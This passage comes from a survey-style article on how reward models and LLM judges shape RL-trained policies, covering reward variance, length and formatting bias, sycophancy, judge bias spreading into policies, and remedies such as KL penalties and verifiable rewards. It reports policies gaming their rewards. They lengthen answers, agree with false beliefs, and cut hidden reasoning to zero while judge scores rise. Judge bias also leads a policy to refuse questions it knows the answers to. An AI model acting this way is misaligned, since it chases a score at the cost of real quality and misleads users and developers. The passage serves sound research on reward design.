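LLMBar and Chat Hard have few pairs of the kind that best predicted the PPO results, because most of their rejected responses are off topic.

### When the rewards are too close together

Reinforcement learning depends on differences between rewards. RLOO, for example, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives four responses 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, the best one scores 4 points above the average of the others. If another gives them 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the difference is 0.2. Both reward models rank the responses perfectly, but the second pushes the policy towards the best response only a twentieth as hard.

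Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance, meaning the variance of the rewards over responses the policy is likely to write. They prove that, when this variance is low, neither the reward nor true quality can rise quickly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

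Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of every response separately, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate model only needs to score one very good response far above all the others.

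Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so low variance means that a reward model gives the policy's likely responses similar rewards, not that it has a smaller reward scale.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO and used ArmoRM's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, some written by the policy and others from UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by narrowing the spread of ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models and ArmoRM itself, with accuracy in per cent.

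| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM was perfectly accurate but raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect reward models did better than the original ArmoRM. After one epoch, true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with true quality, at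 0.94.

The correlation of 0.83 comes from six reward models, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlations for accuracy also depend on including a reward model built to be accurate and slow. The experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough, but not how often an ordinary accurate reward model has this problem. Fast early improvement also doesn't guarantee a good final result, since true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell in longer runs with the imperfect reward models.

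Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depended on the policy. They trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these did not lead to higher true quality because it was inaccurate.

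In best-of-N, by contrast, only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results.

Suppose a judge takes off 5 points when a response answers the wrong question. Among responses on the right topic, it gives a better answer only 0.05 points more than a worse one, and a longer answer 0.1 points more than a shorter one. This judge could score 100% on LLMBar's off-topic pairs despite its stronger preference for length. In training, the policy's own samples are nearly all on topic, so the 5-point penalty hardly ever applies. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a better answer by 2.7 and the odds of a longer one by 7.4.

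LLM judges that give whole-number scores can give different responses the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this with two rates. One is the average share of response pairs for the same prompt that get identical rewards. The other is the share of prompts for which every response gets the same reward. The policy learns nothing from these prompts. A developer can calculate both rates before training by having the judge score samples from the starting policy.

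### Whether policies take up the judge's cues

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured a reward model's preference for length before training and the length of the policy's responses afterwards. They used three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered at length), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). For each one they trained an ordinary reward model and tried three remedies:

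- Balancing the data so that longer responses did not win more often.
- Adding pairs in which the rejected response came from a different prompt.
- Dropping some of the training pairs, based on how confidently an earlier reward model had judged them.

The first number in each cell is the correlation between length and reward across eight responses to the same prompt. The second is the policy's average response length in tokens after PPO.

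| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – / 100 | – / 203 | – / 59 |
| Ordinary | 0.72 / 230 | 0.55 / 257 | 0.67 / 94 |
| Balanced data | −0.13 / – | −0.09 / 148 | 0.62 / 82 |
| Added mismatched pairs | 0.35 / 139 | 0.37 / 256 | 0.43 / 112 |
| Some pairs dropped | 0.67 / 141 | 0.31 / 244 | 0.57 / 97 |

(The paper gives no length for the balanced WebGPT reward model, which had an accuracy of only 52.6%.)

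With the ordinary reward models, the policies' responses grew most where reward correlated most strongly with length. On Stack, balancing removed this correlation, and responses became shorter than at the start. Across all 11 runs, the reward's correlation with length has a 0.72 correlation with the proportional growth in response length. Without the balanced Stack run, this falls to 0.50, and on RLCD the policy trained with the reward model that had the weakest preference for length produced the longest responses. A reward model's preference for length is therefore a useful sign that responses may grow, but it doesn't reliably predict how long they will become.

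To see how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after PPO. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They then trained policies with a reward based only on how close a response was to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred these policies to the starting ones in 56% to 64% of comparisons, about as often as they preferred policies trained with the learned reward models. The annotators may have favoured length themselves, but picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy won only 48% to 57% of comparisons.

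Selecting responses with a biased reward model can also make formatting more common. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model trained on data that deliberately favoured bold text and lists picked the best of several candidate responses. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. An ordinary reward model produced the same trend, though typically a weaker one.

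Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They measured how much reward models favoured agreement in the starting policy's responses, and report that this preference predicted whether optimisation would make agreement more or less common. Because the measurement used the policy's own responses, it reflects cues the policy produces, which a benchmark score may not.

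Yue and Vance (2026) report the largest recent experiment in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, they trained two policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Each policy earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for abstaining. Training with a judge that rewarded long answers made the policy's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

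When a judge wrongly accepted an individual answer, the policy learned that answer, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Bias against a whole kind of question spread much further. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama policy had answered correctly before training. A strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known when asked questions that weren't in the training set. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave 94% of them correctly, so it had not forgotten them.

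To show that the 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance changed them by hand and kept everything else fixed. Llama refused 31% of the former capitals when the grader rejected none of the 12 answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all 12.

One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day states, a much sharper split than the judge's error rates would have predicted. This bias depends on the type of question, not the look of the answer, so it may not show how a bias towards polished answers would spread.

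These experiments show that policies can learn a judge's biases. But none of them tested a range of judges on a cue benchmark such as CALM or JudgeBiasBench and then measured how far the policy trained with each judge moved towards the same cues. RM-Bench's comparison of four policies comes closest, but three of its reward models had similar scores.

A flawed judge doesn't always produce a visibly worse policy. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained policies with seven verifiers and tested the policies on professional questions in finance and law. The verifiers differed widely in accuracy, but the policies scored within a few points of each other in law, and better verifiers didn't consistently produce better policies in either field. Scores like these could still miss differences in the length or tone of the policies' answers.

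### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

The usual protection is the KL penalty in the PPO objective. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, quality was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

Singhal and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.12. This cut the average response on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but left length almost unchanged on RLCD. On all three datasets, simulated annotators chose the policies trained with the higher weight over those trained with the lower one in only 43% to 45% of comparisons. Yue and Vance also used a KL penalty, but their policies still stopped answering questions about former states.

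A general penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. Shapira and colleagues instead derive the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing. It penalises only responses that agree with the user's false belief. If agreement adds half a point to every such response, the correction subtracts half a point. This penalty requires identifying the cue in each response, so it can't protect against biases that nobody has noticed. Penalising a known cue can also fail. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length directly, training often stopped improving the reward.

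### Refreshing the judge

A developer can retrain the reward model during training on new responses from the current policy. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise final quality by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

where $\beta$ and $d$ come from their PPO curve. They did not test this. By the same calculation, refreshing would not reduce the loss from random noise in the reward.

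Razin and colleagues' results support training the reward model on the policy's own responses. Raising the share of training pairs drawn from those responses from none to all doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0%. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses fell from 76.2% to 63.0%, so a fixed benchmark might have given a higher score to the reward model that was worse for training. The new labels came from ArmoRM, which the experiment treated as the standard of true quality. If a biased LLM judge supplied them instead, the retrained reward model would probably learn the same bias again.

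Adding more judges has a similar limit. Yue and Vance replaced their judge with a majority vote of five, but the two policies still refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they could previously name, because the judges were uncertain in the same cases. *Judging the Judges* also warns, in a discussion of training on rubrics, that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share. Wu and colleagues used paraphrases to make a reward model more robust, but this helps only with the kinds of variation the model learns to ignore.

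### Verifiable rewards

For tasks with checkable answers, a developer can replace the judge with an answer key or a program. In Yue and Vance's experiment, policies trained with the answer key refused at most 2% of the former capitals they had known. On PopQA, one of the question sets, Llama's score rose from 80.7 to 83.7 with the answer key but fell to 69.0 with the strict judge. Training could still be unstable with correct rewards. On another question set, four of the six runs that trained the Qwen policy with the answer key ended with the policy answering "I don't know" to every question.

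The policy's own answers can sometimes replace the answer key. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and rewarded the answer that most samples agreed on. On average across their question sets, policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key. They refused about one in ten of the former-capital questions, far fewer than policies trained with the strict judge. This works for short factual answers, which are easy to compare, but it's not obvious how to take such a vote on essays.

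Mixing judge and verifier rewards is one possible compromise for a policy that also has to handle open-ended tasks, but *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that a 70:30 mix of judge and verifier prompts failed. The paper also describes a run that rewarded the policy for shortening its reasoning, which was hidden from the judge. The average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. The paper recommends setting a limit on a property such as length and penalising the policy only when it goes beyond that limit.
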